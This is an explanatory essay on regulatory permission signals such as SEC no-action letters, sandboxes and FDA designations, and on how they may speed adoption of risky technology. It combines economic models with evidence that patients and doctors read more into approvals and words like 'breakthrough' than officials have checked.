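# Regulatory permission signals and how fast risky technology is adopted

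## What is a regulatory permission signal, and what forms does it take?

A regulatory permission signal is a statement or act by which a regulator indicates that an activity may proceed, without granting full approval based on evidence. Companies usually need one when existing rules forbid, or might forbid, a product that the rule-writers did not foresee. The company wants to know whether it will get into trouble, but the regulator may not know enough to write a new rule, or may not be able to write one in time. Instead, the regulator sends a letter, waives a requirement, admits the company to a supervised trial, or announces that it will leave the matter alone for now. Regulators of finance, medicine, aviation and the environment have done this for decades, and some governments now do it for AI.

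One example involves the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository that holds securities for banks and brokers and records who is entitled to what. DTC wanted to run a pilot in which some of those records would be digital tokens on a blockchain. It asked the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, for a no-action letter, in which the staff would agree not to recommend enforcement action against it under certain securities provisions. The staff agreed on December 11, 2025, in the SEC's *No-Action Letter Request Related to The Depository Trust Company's Development* (2025).

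The SEC staff's no-action letter gives DTC three years for its tokenization pilot, counted from the launch, which DTC planned for the second half of 2026. The letter then expires automatically, and the staff may modify or revoke it sooner, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for DTC's Tokenization Pilot* (2026). During the pilot, DTC does not count the tokens as collateral or for settlement. Still, DTC can start much earlier than it could by the ordinary route, filing a rule change and waiting for approval, as the legal site freewritings.law points out.

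The staff spoke only about what they themselves would recommend, based on the facts DTC had described. They did not promise that the pilot is lawful or that tokenized records are safe for investors. In *No Action Letters*, an explanation for investors, the SEC adds that its staff may change positions taken in earlier letters, and that they sometimes let other companies in substantially similar circumstances rely on a letter. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce praised the pilot as "a significant incremental step in moving markets onchain", in a statement quoted in *SEC Staff Provides No-Action Relief for DTC's Tokenization Pilot* (2025). Her praise is also a permission signal, and is easier to quote than the letter, though it has no legal effect.

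### The main forms

A no-action letter usually goes to one company, though staff can extend the same treatment to a class. In April 2026, the SEC division that had written to DTC announced that it would not object if providers of certain software for trading crypto securities operated without registering as brokers. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) lists 12 conditions. Providers may charge users per transaction, which the SEC has long considered a "hallmark" of a broker, but may not accept payment for order flow, which is money from trading firms in return for customers' orders. The relief ends after five years unless the staff change or withdraw it first, and the law firm Pillsbury interprets it as a temporary enforcement position rather than a lasting framework. Another law firm, Chapman,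 notes that a month earlier the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, had addressed similar wallet software in a letter to a single company, Phantom.

A comfort letter is an informal letter reassuring a firm that an authority sees no present reason to act against it. The best-known ones come from European competition law. Until 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement with a competitor and ask for a formal ruling. The Commission received far more notifications than it could rule on, so it closed many files with a short comfort letter. US environmental officials write a different kind of comfort letter to prospective buyers of contaminated land, where the law can make a new owner pay to clean up a previous owner's waste. In it, they tell the buyer what the agency knows about the site and whether it plans to act there. The letter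 does not release the buyer from liability.

In an advisory opinion, an agency answers a legal question about a proposed arrangement, usually with reasons. Some statutes make the answer binding on the agency. The inspector general of the US health department, for instance, gives binding opinions on whether a deal would break the law against medical kickbacks.

A waiver lifts a legal duty, unlike a no-action letter from agency staff. Some waiver powers come with a safety test. The US aviation regulator, for example, may waive drone rules when an operator shows that its alternative is just as safe. Other waiver powers come with almost no test. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how US agencies relieve people of legal obligations, cites the communications regulator, which may waive any of its own regulations for "good cause".

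Under enforcement discretion, a legal duty stays in place but the agency chooses not to enforce it, either for one firm or for a whole class of products. An agency needs no special statute to do this for a particular firm, because the Supreme Court treats that choice as inherent in the agency's job. The relief can outlast its original end date. In September 2021, SEC staff said they would not enforce a disclosure rule for bonds until January 2022, and further letters moved the date to January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* (2023).

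In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products on real users under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Through an emergency use authorization, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency, based on weaker evidence than approval requires. The FDA issued many of these for tests, treatments and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

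The table gives the usual case for each form. Individual letters and statutes depart from it.

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | One firm or a class | Safety review | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Agency staff, sometimes the agency itself | Formally no one, though the agency normally honors it | Usually one firm | Staff may weigh risks but make no finding | Open-ended or fixed; revocable |
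| Comfort letter (EU competition) | European Commission officials | No one | Parties to one agreement | None; competition only | Until the facts change or officials reopen the file |
| Comfort letter (US contaminated land) | Environmental Protection Agency | No one | One site and buyer | Existing knowledge of the site, no new assessment | Speaks as of its date |
| Advisory opinion | Agency or its legal office | Sometimes the agency, toward the requester | Usually one requester | Rarely; the question is legal | Until the agency rescinds or changes it |
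| Sandbox admission | Regulator running the program | The regulator, as far as the terms go | Selected firms | Screening at entry, monitoring during the test | Fixed test period; early removal possible |
| Waiver | Agency with power to lift the duty | The agency, while the waiver lasts | Usually one firm | Depends on the statute | Fixed term or until revocation |
| Enforcement discretion | Agency or its staff | Usually no one | Either | Often none | Until a set date or a change of policy |
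| Emergency use authorization | FDA | The FDA, until it revokes | One product | Yes, on weaker evidence | Ends with the emergency declaration or by revocation |
| Non-binding endorsement | Any official | No one | Either | None required | No term; officials can retract it |
| Full approval | Agency with licensing power | The agency, until lawful withdrawal | One product or firm | Yes, against a legal standard | Long or indefinite; withdrawal needs grounds and procedure |

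Full approval differs from other permission signals because officials examine evidence and conclude that the product meets a legal standard. They normally need legal grounds to undo that conclusion. The amount of evidence they examine varies a great deal. Coglianese and colleagues point out that 73 percent of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2018 went through programs that skip or shorten major steps. Boeing's 737 MAX was also certified, but under an amended certificate, which typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new aircraft type. Approval may therefore involve less scrutiny than a buyer assumes.

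### How the SEC's letters became a body of guidance

The SEC's practice grew out of a poorly defined exemption in the Securities Act of 1933. The Act requires stock to be registered before anyone offers it to the public, but exempts ordinary trades. The exemption does not cover an "underwriter", which includes anyone who bought the stock from the issuing company "with a view to" distributing it. A shareholder with unregistered stock therefore had to know how officials would judge his intent when he bought it. If he sold after six months, the staff would probably infer that he had always meant to resell, though they might accept that he had bought to invest if he had since suffered an unforeseeable financial disaster.

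SEC staff wrote no-action letters in reply to written requests. By 1968 one division was producing about 5,000 a year, roughly four-fifths of the staff's total, according to Lockhart's *SEC No-Action Letters*, an early-1970s examination of the process. The Commission treated its staff's assurances as binding on itself, although no court had settled whether it had to. In October 1970 it announced that it would make the letters public, but warned that nobody should regard them as binding precedents.

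Lawyers could now read what the staff had told everyone else, regardless of any warning. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, wanted the SEC to include facts and reasons in its letters. According to a dissent printed with the recommendation in ACUS's *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act of 1933*, staff who knew they were writing precedent would start to hedge, spoiling a source of "quick, helpful, trustworthy guidance". In 1972 the SEC moved much of the resale question into a formal rule with objective tests, but the staff kept issuing letters in other areas. Nagy (1998) complained in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* that many courts were accepting the staff's views as definitive without analyzing the law themselves.

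Peirce has made a related complaint from inside the Commission, which Law360 reported in *SEC's Peirce Says 'No-Action' Relief Has Become Secret Law*. She does not oppose every use of no-action relief, and she welcomed DTC's pilot. She also commended the staff for the 2026 statement on crypto software and asked for something more permanent.

### Consumer finance and the sandbox

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for household loans, cards and payments, adopted its own letter policy in February 2016. The policy, published in the Federal Register (2016), allowed staff to tell a company that they had "no present intention" to recommend action over specific aspects of a product under specific provisions. A letter was not an interpretation of the law, a waiver or a safe harbor (a legal provision that shields conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions). Staff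 could revoke it at any time, and it did not bind courts or other regulators.

Applicants had to explain the risks to consumers candidly and promise not to claim that the Bureau had licensed or endorsed the product. The promise guarded against over-reading, which means inferring more from a permission signal than its terms support. But the Bureau itself counted on the letter having some influence beyond its terms. When commenters asked it to protect an applicant's business partners too, it refused to cover firms that had not applied, and added that in many cases such firms would "draw sufficient comfort" from the applicant's letter.

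The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had expected one to three usable applications for no-action letters a year, but in nearly three years it issued only one letter, to the online lender Upstart. The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) was meant to increase that number, with the SEC, which issued scores of letters a year, as the model. Bureau officials rather than staff would now sign the letters, so that companies need not fear that other staff would disagree and reverse them. The Bureau also proposed to drop the sentence that let staff revoke a letter at any time for any reason. Consumer groups objected that such letters would restrict later enforcement and so amounted to rules made without the rulemaking procedure. The Bureau rejected this, saying it was still only exercising discretion.

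A companion policy of 2019 set up a sandbox in the United States. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had published the plan for the first well-known sandbox in November 2015, and regulators elsewhere soon copied it. Mayer Brown's *New Action on No-Action Letters* (2025) explains that one benefit of the American version was legal protection, because approved companies could rely on safe harbors already written into certain statutes.

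The CFPB let its no-action letter and sandbox policies expire in September 2022, saying they had failed to advance innovation that benefits consumers and had not been transparent enough, according to ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022), a notice from a trade group for community banks. The Bureau revived both in January 2025 with stricter terms. Some companies had negotiated conditions and then altered the product, Banking Dive reported, so the new policies provided for automatic rescission. Four months later, both policies appeared on the list of withdrawn guidance in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the Bureau's fourth change of course in nine years.

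### How common such relief is

Coglianese and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure regulatory relief across US federal law. They call such relief "unrules" and divide it into two types. Carveouts exempt everyone who fits a category and are usually written into the rule itself. Dispensations give a particular party relief from an existing rule, as DTC's letter does.

They counted how often legal texts used five terms that relieve people of duties (waive, exclude, except, exempt, variance) and five that impose them, such as "shall" and "must". In the 2017 Code of Federal Regulations they found 241,225 of the first kind and 1,429,897 of the second, or one relieving word for every 5.9 imposing ones. In the 2016 Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, the ratio was one to 5.1. Two coders with legal training read a sample of 150 words in context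 and found that 95 percent had the expected meaning.

I would be wrong to read those ratios as a count of permission signals.

Almost half of the relieving words in the Code are "except", which mostly marks a carveout, and much of the rest authorizes agencies to grant relief but doesn't show how often they do. A count of Federal Register documents comes closer to measuring that. From 1979 to 2016, agencies labeled an average of 567 documents a year as waivers or exemptions, about one for every six final rules. That figure is surely too low, because agencies seldom have to publish grants of relief in the Register, and it leaves out informal decisions not to enforce.

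Coglianese and colleagues also argue that agencies generally face more procedure and closer court review when they impose an obligation than when they lift one. This weaker scrutiny of relief matters most when the relief remains in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships' discharges from water pollution requirements because, as one of its officials later said, the agency did not think they were important. Ships continued to release ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades, introducing zebra mussels, which clog pipes and cause millions of dollars in damage a year.

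### Speed, liability and the freedom to regulate later

A letter like DTC's can have three effects: DTC may start its pilot sooner, banks and investors may take up tokenized securities faster, and they may do so before safeguards are ready. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others, and the last two depend on how banks and investors respond to the news.

Liability concerns what happens after a failure, when an injured customer sues or another regulator steps in. A company may misjudge its liability, acting as if a regulator's letter protected it when its legal duties have not changed.

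A regulator may also keep the power to withdraw its permission. The SEC's staff can revoke DTC's letter whenever they like, but by the time they want to, banks may have bought systems and moved assets because of it. Lawyers call such investments reliance interests, and the larger they grow, the harder it is for the regulator to withdraw permission.

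## Why might permission change how fast a technology is adopted?

Permission can speed adoption through four channels: lower legal risk, apparent proof of quality, lower expected liability, and pressure to follow a permitted rival. For example, after the SEC staff sent DTC its letter, regulators were less likely to shut the pilot down. Managers at a bank deciding whether to build systems for tokenized securities might also have taken the letter as a sign that the technology works, or assumed that nobody could sue them if it failed. If a competitor started building, they might not have wanted to be late. Each channel affects different people at different times, so evidence can sometimes tell the channels apart.

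### Legal risk and the value of waiting

Suppose a product costs a company 100 to launch, which it cannot recover. The product earns 180 if the regulator tolerates it and 20 if the regulator stops it. The company puts the chance of toleration at 60 percent. If it launches now, its expected revenue is 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 20 = 116, so its expected profit is 16.

But suppose the regulator will rule on the product in a year. A company that waits spends the 100 only if the regulator approves, and then makes 80. A 60 percent chance of making 80 is worth 48 next year, or 43.6 today at a discount rate of 10 percent. The company therefore waits, even though launching now would make money on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open "option value". Here it comes from avoiding a 40 percent chance of losing 80.

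If a permission signal raises the chance of toleration to 95 percent, launching now is worth 72 and waiting is worth 69.1, so the company launches. The chance must be above about 92 percent for launching now to be the better choice. A weaker signal that raised the chance from 60 to 80 percent would triple the value of launching now to 48, but the company would still wait because waiting would be worth 58.2. So a letter can be very valuable to a company without changing its launch date, especially if staff can revoke it at any time. The decision also depends on the date of the ruling. At 80 percent, the company would wait up to about three years for an answer.

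Many companies can run a small trial instead of deploying a technology fully or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for a firm considering AI. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, finds that piloting first is best when the firm learns enough from its own use of the technology, and that greater uncertainty makes full deployment harder to justify. A sandbox might therefore lead to many more pilots without many more full launches.

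### Permission as evidence of quality

Customers and investors often cannot judge a new product themselves, so they look for clues about its quality. In signaling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, an action reveals a firm's quality if good firms can take it more easily than bad firms can. Applying to a regulatory sandbox could be such a signal if firms with weak products expect officials to notice the weakness. In certification theory, the clue comes from an outsider who examines firms and picks the better ones.

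In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) combine these two ideas into a "screening effect". They contrast it with a "momentum effect", which is whatever firms gain from taking part. To separate the two, they compare firms in the UK sandbox with similar firms outside it, and compare the sandbox firms before and after entry. They find some evidence of screening and none of momentum. They also quote a Deloitte report in which firms said admission had made them more credible to investors and customers, although the regulator insisted it did not "pick winners".

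The credibility a firm deserves for having a letter depends on how often officials let unsafe products through. Suppose half of all applicants have safe products, and staff give letters to 80 percent of the safe applicants and 60 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 applicants, 40 with safe products and 30 with unsafe products get letters. A firm with a letter therefore has a 57 percent chance of having a safe product, only slightly higher than the 50 percent chance for any applicant.

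An audience that believes only 10 percent of unsafe applicants get letters would expect 40 safe firms and 5 unsafe ones among the recipients, and infer an 89 percent chance that a product with a letter is safe. A hospital that requires at least an 80 percent chance would then over-read the letter and buy a product it should turn down. The same mistake hurts firms without a letter, because the audience puts their products' chance of being safe at 18 percent when it is actually 33 percent.

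These numbers present a favorable case for the letter as evidence of safety. If staff considered only a legal question unrelated to safety, they would give letters to safe and unsafe firms at the same rate. The chance that a firm with a letter is safe would then stay at 50 percent, however carefully the staff worked.

### Liability and rivals

In the investment example, a company with a 95 percent chance of toleration preferred launching now, worth 72, to waiting, worth 69.1. Suppose safeguards will be ready in a year, and launching before then causes expected harm of 30 to outsiders. A company that must pay for the harm would get only 42 from launching now, so it waits. A company that thinks permission removes its liability still compares 72 with 69.1, so it launches now. If we count the harm to outsiders, its early launch is worth 27.1 less than waiting.

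Launching early gains the company so little that it goes ahead only if it expects to pay for less than about a tenth of the harm. It does not need to believe that it is completely protected. A court may later make it pay in full, but only after people have been hurt.

There is evidence that companies respond to liability. Galasso and Luo, cited in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. Viscusi and Moore (1993), cited by Hellmann and colleagues, showed that lower liability can substantially increase innovation. Both studies are about liability law itself, and about invention rather than adoption. They make it plausible that a company would also respond to protection it only imagines, but they don't test this.

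A rival's permission can lead a company to launch sooner even if the company's own legal position stays the same. In the earlier example, the company with a 60 percent chance of toleration preferred waiting (43.6) to launching (16). If a rival gets a letter and starts signing up customers, so that a launch next year would earn only 125 instead of 180, the value of waiting falls to 13.6. That is less than the 16 from launching now, so the company launches at once, although it is no more likely to be tolerated and its safeguards are no better.

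Rivals may also follow because they have learned what the regulator will accept. Hellmann and colleagues describe how the UK's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves by taking short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms then knew the regulator would probably accept the same arrangement. Here the first channel, lower legal risk, extends to firms that never applied for permission. It should affect firms with the same legal problem, even if they sell to different customers, whereas competitive pressure should affect firms that want the same customers.

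| Channel | Who should respond | When | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower legal risk | Firms with large costs they cannot recover | Once the chance of being stopped is low enough | Easy revocation; a clear ruling expected soon |
| Apparent proof of quality | Customers and investors, especially those who cannot judge the product | When they hear of the permission, even before any trial results | A plain explanation of what officials checked |
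| Lower expected liability | Firms whose products can injure outsiders | When they come to believe that permission protects them | Legal advice or a court ruling that it does not |
| Pressure from rivals | Competitors without permission | When the permitted firm launches or announces a launch | Little advantage in being early |

Comparing private and public signals is another way to separate the channels. Before the SEC began publishing its letters in the 1970s, a company that kept its letter private could still benefit from lower legal risk, but the letter couldn't impress customers or alarm competitors. If a permission signal speeds adoption only once it becomes public, lower legal risk for the recipient is probably not the main reason.

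### The best pace when harm is uncertain

Faster adoption is not bad in itself, because delay has drawbacks too. We need some idea of the right speed before we can say that permission makes a technology spread too fast.

Acemoglu and Lensman built one of the first economic models of this question in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

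In the model, a sector should switch when the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the current chance that disaster strikes, multiplied by the chance that the sector is stuck and by the present value of what it would lose if stuck. The chance of disaster falls as time passes without one. Acemoglu and Lensman start it at 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, the chance is about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

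The best path is therefore gradual, starting with the least dangerous sectors. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the illustration, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back after a disaster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. The better technology spreads more slowly because, in this model, faster progress also makes a disaster worse. If the damage is less severe, faster progress favors faster adoption.

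Private firms adopt the technology faster than this if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change its order, so they consider banning use in only the most dangerous sectors until a set date, which can. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is quite different from a supervised trial of selected firms. They prove that if firms ignore part of the damage, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone, but a regulator would have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

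I would not rely on the 40- and 60-year figures, because they depend on numbers that Acemoglu and Lensman themselves call hugely uncertain. A more basic problem is that people in the model learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms are discovered only through use. Suppose that adopting a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, with a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 40 per period. The second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. On average, adoption loses 2 in the first period (10 − 0.3 × 40). But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society can stop using it if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 on average, for a total of 4.3. Early adoption is worthwhile in this case, even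 though a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt.

If society cannot stop using the technology, the gain of 4.3 in the same example becomes a loss of 3.8. There is a 30 percent chance of a further net loss of 30 in the second period, which reduces the expected value by 8.1 in today's terms. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a planner who was optimistic at the start should slow down, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want a partial rollout to learn more. He thinks laboratory tests can work well for drugs or building materials but are less suited to harms that emerge as people change their behavior, such as students losing motivation when AI can do their assignments.

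The case for early permission is strongest when a product can be withdrawn and when using it reveals harms that testing would miss. Someone also has to look for those harms. If a regulator allows a product onto the market but collects no reports of failures, it accepts the risks of early use but learns little from it.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator who does not know what a developer is learning. They warn of "weak optimism", where each step without bad news leaves the developer just hopeful enough to continue, while a regulator with the same belief would stop. They propose leaving the developer free up to a hard limit and moving that limit only when the regulator's own view of the risk changes. This resembles a sandbox with a cap on the number of users.

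*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a later model in which people learn both from use and from the passage of time. The best guarantee against bad outcomes is then a cap on how far a technology may expand in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. Expanding slowly preserves the option to stop at a small scale and gives people time to build safeguards, but if the technology turns out to be good, people lose some of its benefits. The model assumes that nobody can shrink a technology once it has expanded, which is reasonable for knowledge but less so for, say, a fleet of vehicles.

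Waiting helps only if people use the time well, and the timing matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses in AI development for safety research. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but some of that research goes out of date as models improve, and stronger models may make later research more productive. In the paper's main scenario, pausing early is better if research is equally productive throughout and never goes out of date.

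### The lulling effect

Permission may also change how carefully people use a product. The classic example is the child-resistant cap, which US regulators required on aspirin and some other drugs from 1972. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, found no downward shift in poisonings from the products with the new caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He attributed this partly to a "lulling effect", in which parents became less careful and, for example, left the caps off.

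The Wichita Liberty blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* quotes Viscusi's earlier finding that poisonings with analgesics (painkillers) rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. After allowing for higher sales, he attributed 47 percent of the rise to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He did not observe parents becoming careless, and he acknowledged that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behavior during the 1970s.

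Other research on the same caps found large benefits. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compares poison center and national health data from before the requirement with data from two to three years after it, and estimates that the caps reduced accidental swallowing of baby aspirin by 45 to 55 percent. The disagreement may come partly from the method. If poisonings were already falling, a before-and-after comparison counts the whole decline as an effect of the caps, whereas Viscusi looked for a break in the trend.

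Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimate in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that the packaging saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin or oral prescription medicines. For the prescription medicines, they found a death rate up to 45 percent lower than they would otherwise have expected. They allowed for the general decline in fatal accidents among children and for changes in how much medicine people used. The agency was defending its own rules, but its comparison is more careful than a simple before and after. The result is also compatible with some lulling, since a cap that only slows a child down could prevent the worst poisonings without preventing most of them. The review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* reports that more than half of poisoning cases in children still involve substances kept in compliant packaging.

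Research on cars suggests the same. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers responded to safety devices with some more dangerous driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued that this response cancels out the benefit.

That reply is less reassuring for permission signals than for caps and seat belts. A cap makes a bottle harder to open even if parents relax, so it has a benefit to weigh against their carelessness. A no-action letter adds no protection unless officials attach conditions that make the product safer. Without such conditions, nothing offsets the extra harm if the letter makes users less careful. However, parents handle a safety cap every day, while many users of a permitted product will never hear of the letter and so won't become less careful because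 of it.

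## What do people conclude when they hear that a regulator has allowed something?

People who hear that a regulator has allowed a product have to guess what the officials checked. With prescription drugs, researchers can compare those guesses with what the FDA checks. Before approving a drug, the FDA reviews clinical trials to confirm that the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular use. The drug may have outperformed only a placebo, and sometimes the trial had no comparison group. Someone who concludes that an approved drug must be at least as good as its rivals has therefore read too much into the approval.

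### What patients and doctors take approval to mean

*Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) describes an online randomized trial that Schwartz and Woloshin ran with about 3,000 people. Thirty-nine percent mistakenly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. The hospital in the earlier numerical example made the same kind of mistake.

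Other people understand approval roughly correctly, or misunderstand it in some other way. In interviews reported in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, almost all participants knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has several routes to approval. Many thought approval meant that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, or that the drug was "safe and effective". Others assumed that an approved drug "helps most people" or is better than the standard treatment.

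People are also unsure what the FDA reviews. In a national survey summarized in the agency's *Completed Research Projects*, 31 percent of adults wrongly said that it approves prescription drug advertisements, and about half said they did not know.

Many of the doctors who might correct these beliefs share some of them. For *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards*, Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016) contacted a random sample of 1,148 US internists and specialists, and 692 replied. Of these, 85 percent knew that approval typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. But 73 percent wrongly thought it typically means the drug is as effective as others approved for the same condition. Seventy percent thought that approval requires a result that is both statistically significant and clinically important, while 6 percent chose the correct answer, that it requires neither.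 That question may be a harsh test, since it asks about the minimum the FDA requires and a doctor could easily answer with the usual case in mind.

Pharmacists seem to know more than physicians about FDA approval. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, also asked three questions about approval, and 58 percent of their 226 respondents got at least two right, compared with 27 percent of the physicians. However, they recruited pharmacists in advanced clinical practice through a professional organization, and most respondents had postgraduate training.

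### The word "breakthrough"

Since 2012, the FDA has been able to designate a drug as a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests an advantage over existing treatments. That evidence can be a surrogate measure, such as a scan or blood test that stands in for what patients care about, like living longer. The designation is meant to speed up development and review. Because officials grant it before the main evidence is available, it resembles a permission signal more than approval does.

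Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues (2015), in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, tested how the word affects lay readers. According to Reuters Health, they recruited almost 600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to read one of five short descriptions of a newly approved lung cancer drug. All five said that tumors shrank in about half of the patients, that the effect lasted seven months, and that the side effects included diarrhea, nausea and vomiting. One description gave only these facts, another added the word "promising", and a third added "breakthrough". The other two used "breakthrough" together with a warning.

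Of those who read only the facts about the drug, 11 percent rated it very or completely effective. With either "promising" or "breakthrough" added, about 25 percent did. The share who called the evidence strong rose from 43 percent to between 57 and 60 percent, as Live Science reported. Everyone had the same facts, so the difference must come from the added word or from chance. The trial's registry entry, Dartmouth Health's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, gives the number of participants as 600 in one place and 458 in another. Chance is unlikely with either number, because a rise from 11 to 25 percent is more than random assignment would usually produce.

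The FDA used the word "promising" in about half of its press releases on breakthrough drugs. The word has no legal meaning, yet it raised expectations about as much as the official designation did. This makes it more plausible that casual praise from an official, such as Commissioner Peirce's remark about DTC's pilot, can influence an audience.

Kesselheim and colleagues ran a similar test with their physicians. Each read one of four versions of a mock FDA press release about Procampa, an invented lung cancer drug that the agency had approved because it shrank tumors. The table shows the percentage who strongly or somewhat agreed with each statement, calculated from the published counts.

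| Statement | Facts alone | "Breakthrough" added | "Breakthrough" and fast review | "Breakthrough" and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procampa improves survival | 64% | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| There is strong evidence of benefit | 61% | 59% | 55% | 48% |
| I would suggest it to patients with late-stage lung cancer | 93% | 93% | 89% | 89% |

Adding "breakthrough" made almost no difference for these doctors. But nearly two thirds of those who read the facts without that word believed that the drug improves survival, which is more than they could conclude from an approval based on tumor shrinkage.

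The label does mean something to doctors. When asked directly, 77 percent said that when the FDA calls a drug a breakthrough, there is high-quality evidence that it is more effective than current treatments. They probably rely on the label less when they have trial results. If so, a permission signal should matter most when people have no other information, which is often the case with a new product.

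One result from the survey is harder to interpret. Given a choice between two new drugs for a serious condition, 94 percent of the physicians chose "Axabex", described in the question as an FDA-designated breakthrough drug. Only 6 percent chose "Zykanta", described as having early promising results but no proven effect on survival or symptoms. Kesselheim and colleagues treated the drugs as identical because both descriptions fit the legal definition of a breakthrough. But the label wasn't the only difference, since only Zykanta's description mentioned the lack of proven benefit. The physicians may have liked the label or been put off by that statement.

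### What a short explanation can change

The trial by Schwartz and Woloshin also tested a remedy. Some participants received a brief explanation of why the safety of new drugs is uncertain, and then all participants chose between an older and a newer heartburn drug. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 53 percent of those who received the explanation chose the older drug, compared with 34 percent of those who did not. It made no difference whether the explanation included advice on what to do.

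Warnings also helped in the "breakthrough" experiments. Of Krishnamurti's participants who read "breakthrough" with no warning, 31 percent wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. Only 10 to 16 percent believed this when the description added that continued approval may depend, or does depend, on further trials confirming that the drug works. Among the physicians, adding a warning that the effect on survival was unknown reduced the share who believed the evidence was strong by 13 percentage points compared with the facts alone (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 24 points). Half of the physicians who read this warning still agreed that Procampa improves survival.

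The warning made the doctors only 4 points less likely to say they would suggest the drug, and the version that mentioned only fast review produced the same drop. This doesn't necessarily mean the warning failed, because a doctor may reasonably suggest a drug that shrinks tumors to a patient with late-stage lung cancer without knowing whether it prolongs life.

*Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, by Cherla, reports a larger change in intentions, from a May 2025 survey of 1,105 US adults. Participants imagined being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer who had already tried two treatments. They saw a table of benefits and risks for "Zenova", a newly approved drug modeled on a real one, and said whether they would take it. Then each read one of five short statements about gaps in the evidence and answered again. Willingness to take the drug fell most, from 67.9 to 53.3 percent,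 among participants who read that Zenova had only been shown to shrink tumors and that nobody knew whether it helped patients feel better or live longer. It fell by about 5 percentage points, which could be chance, among those who read that patients in the trials had been followed for only a short time.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and no group read a neutral text before answering the second time. The published odds ratio for the tumor statement implies that 40 of the 212 people who read it turned against the drug and 9 turned in its favor. Bad news is unlikely to have persuaded those 9, so some people probably change their answers whenever a survey repeats a question. Others may have guessed what the researcher was looking for.

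It is also unclear whether the statements reduced willingness to take Zenova by correcting over-reading. Before seeing any of them, only 37 percent of participants were certain that the drug would work well, although 67 percent were willing to take it. Many were evidently prepared to gamble, which makes sense when only 10 percent of patients in that situation survive for five years. Across all five statements, willingness fell by 10 points but certainty fell by only 2.5, a change small enough to be due to chance.

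### Disclaimers about legal status

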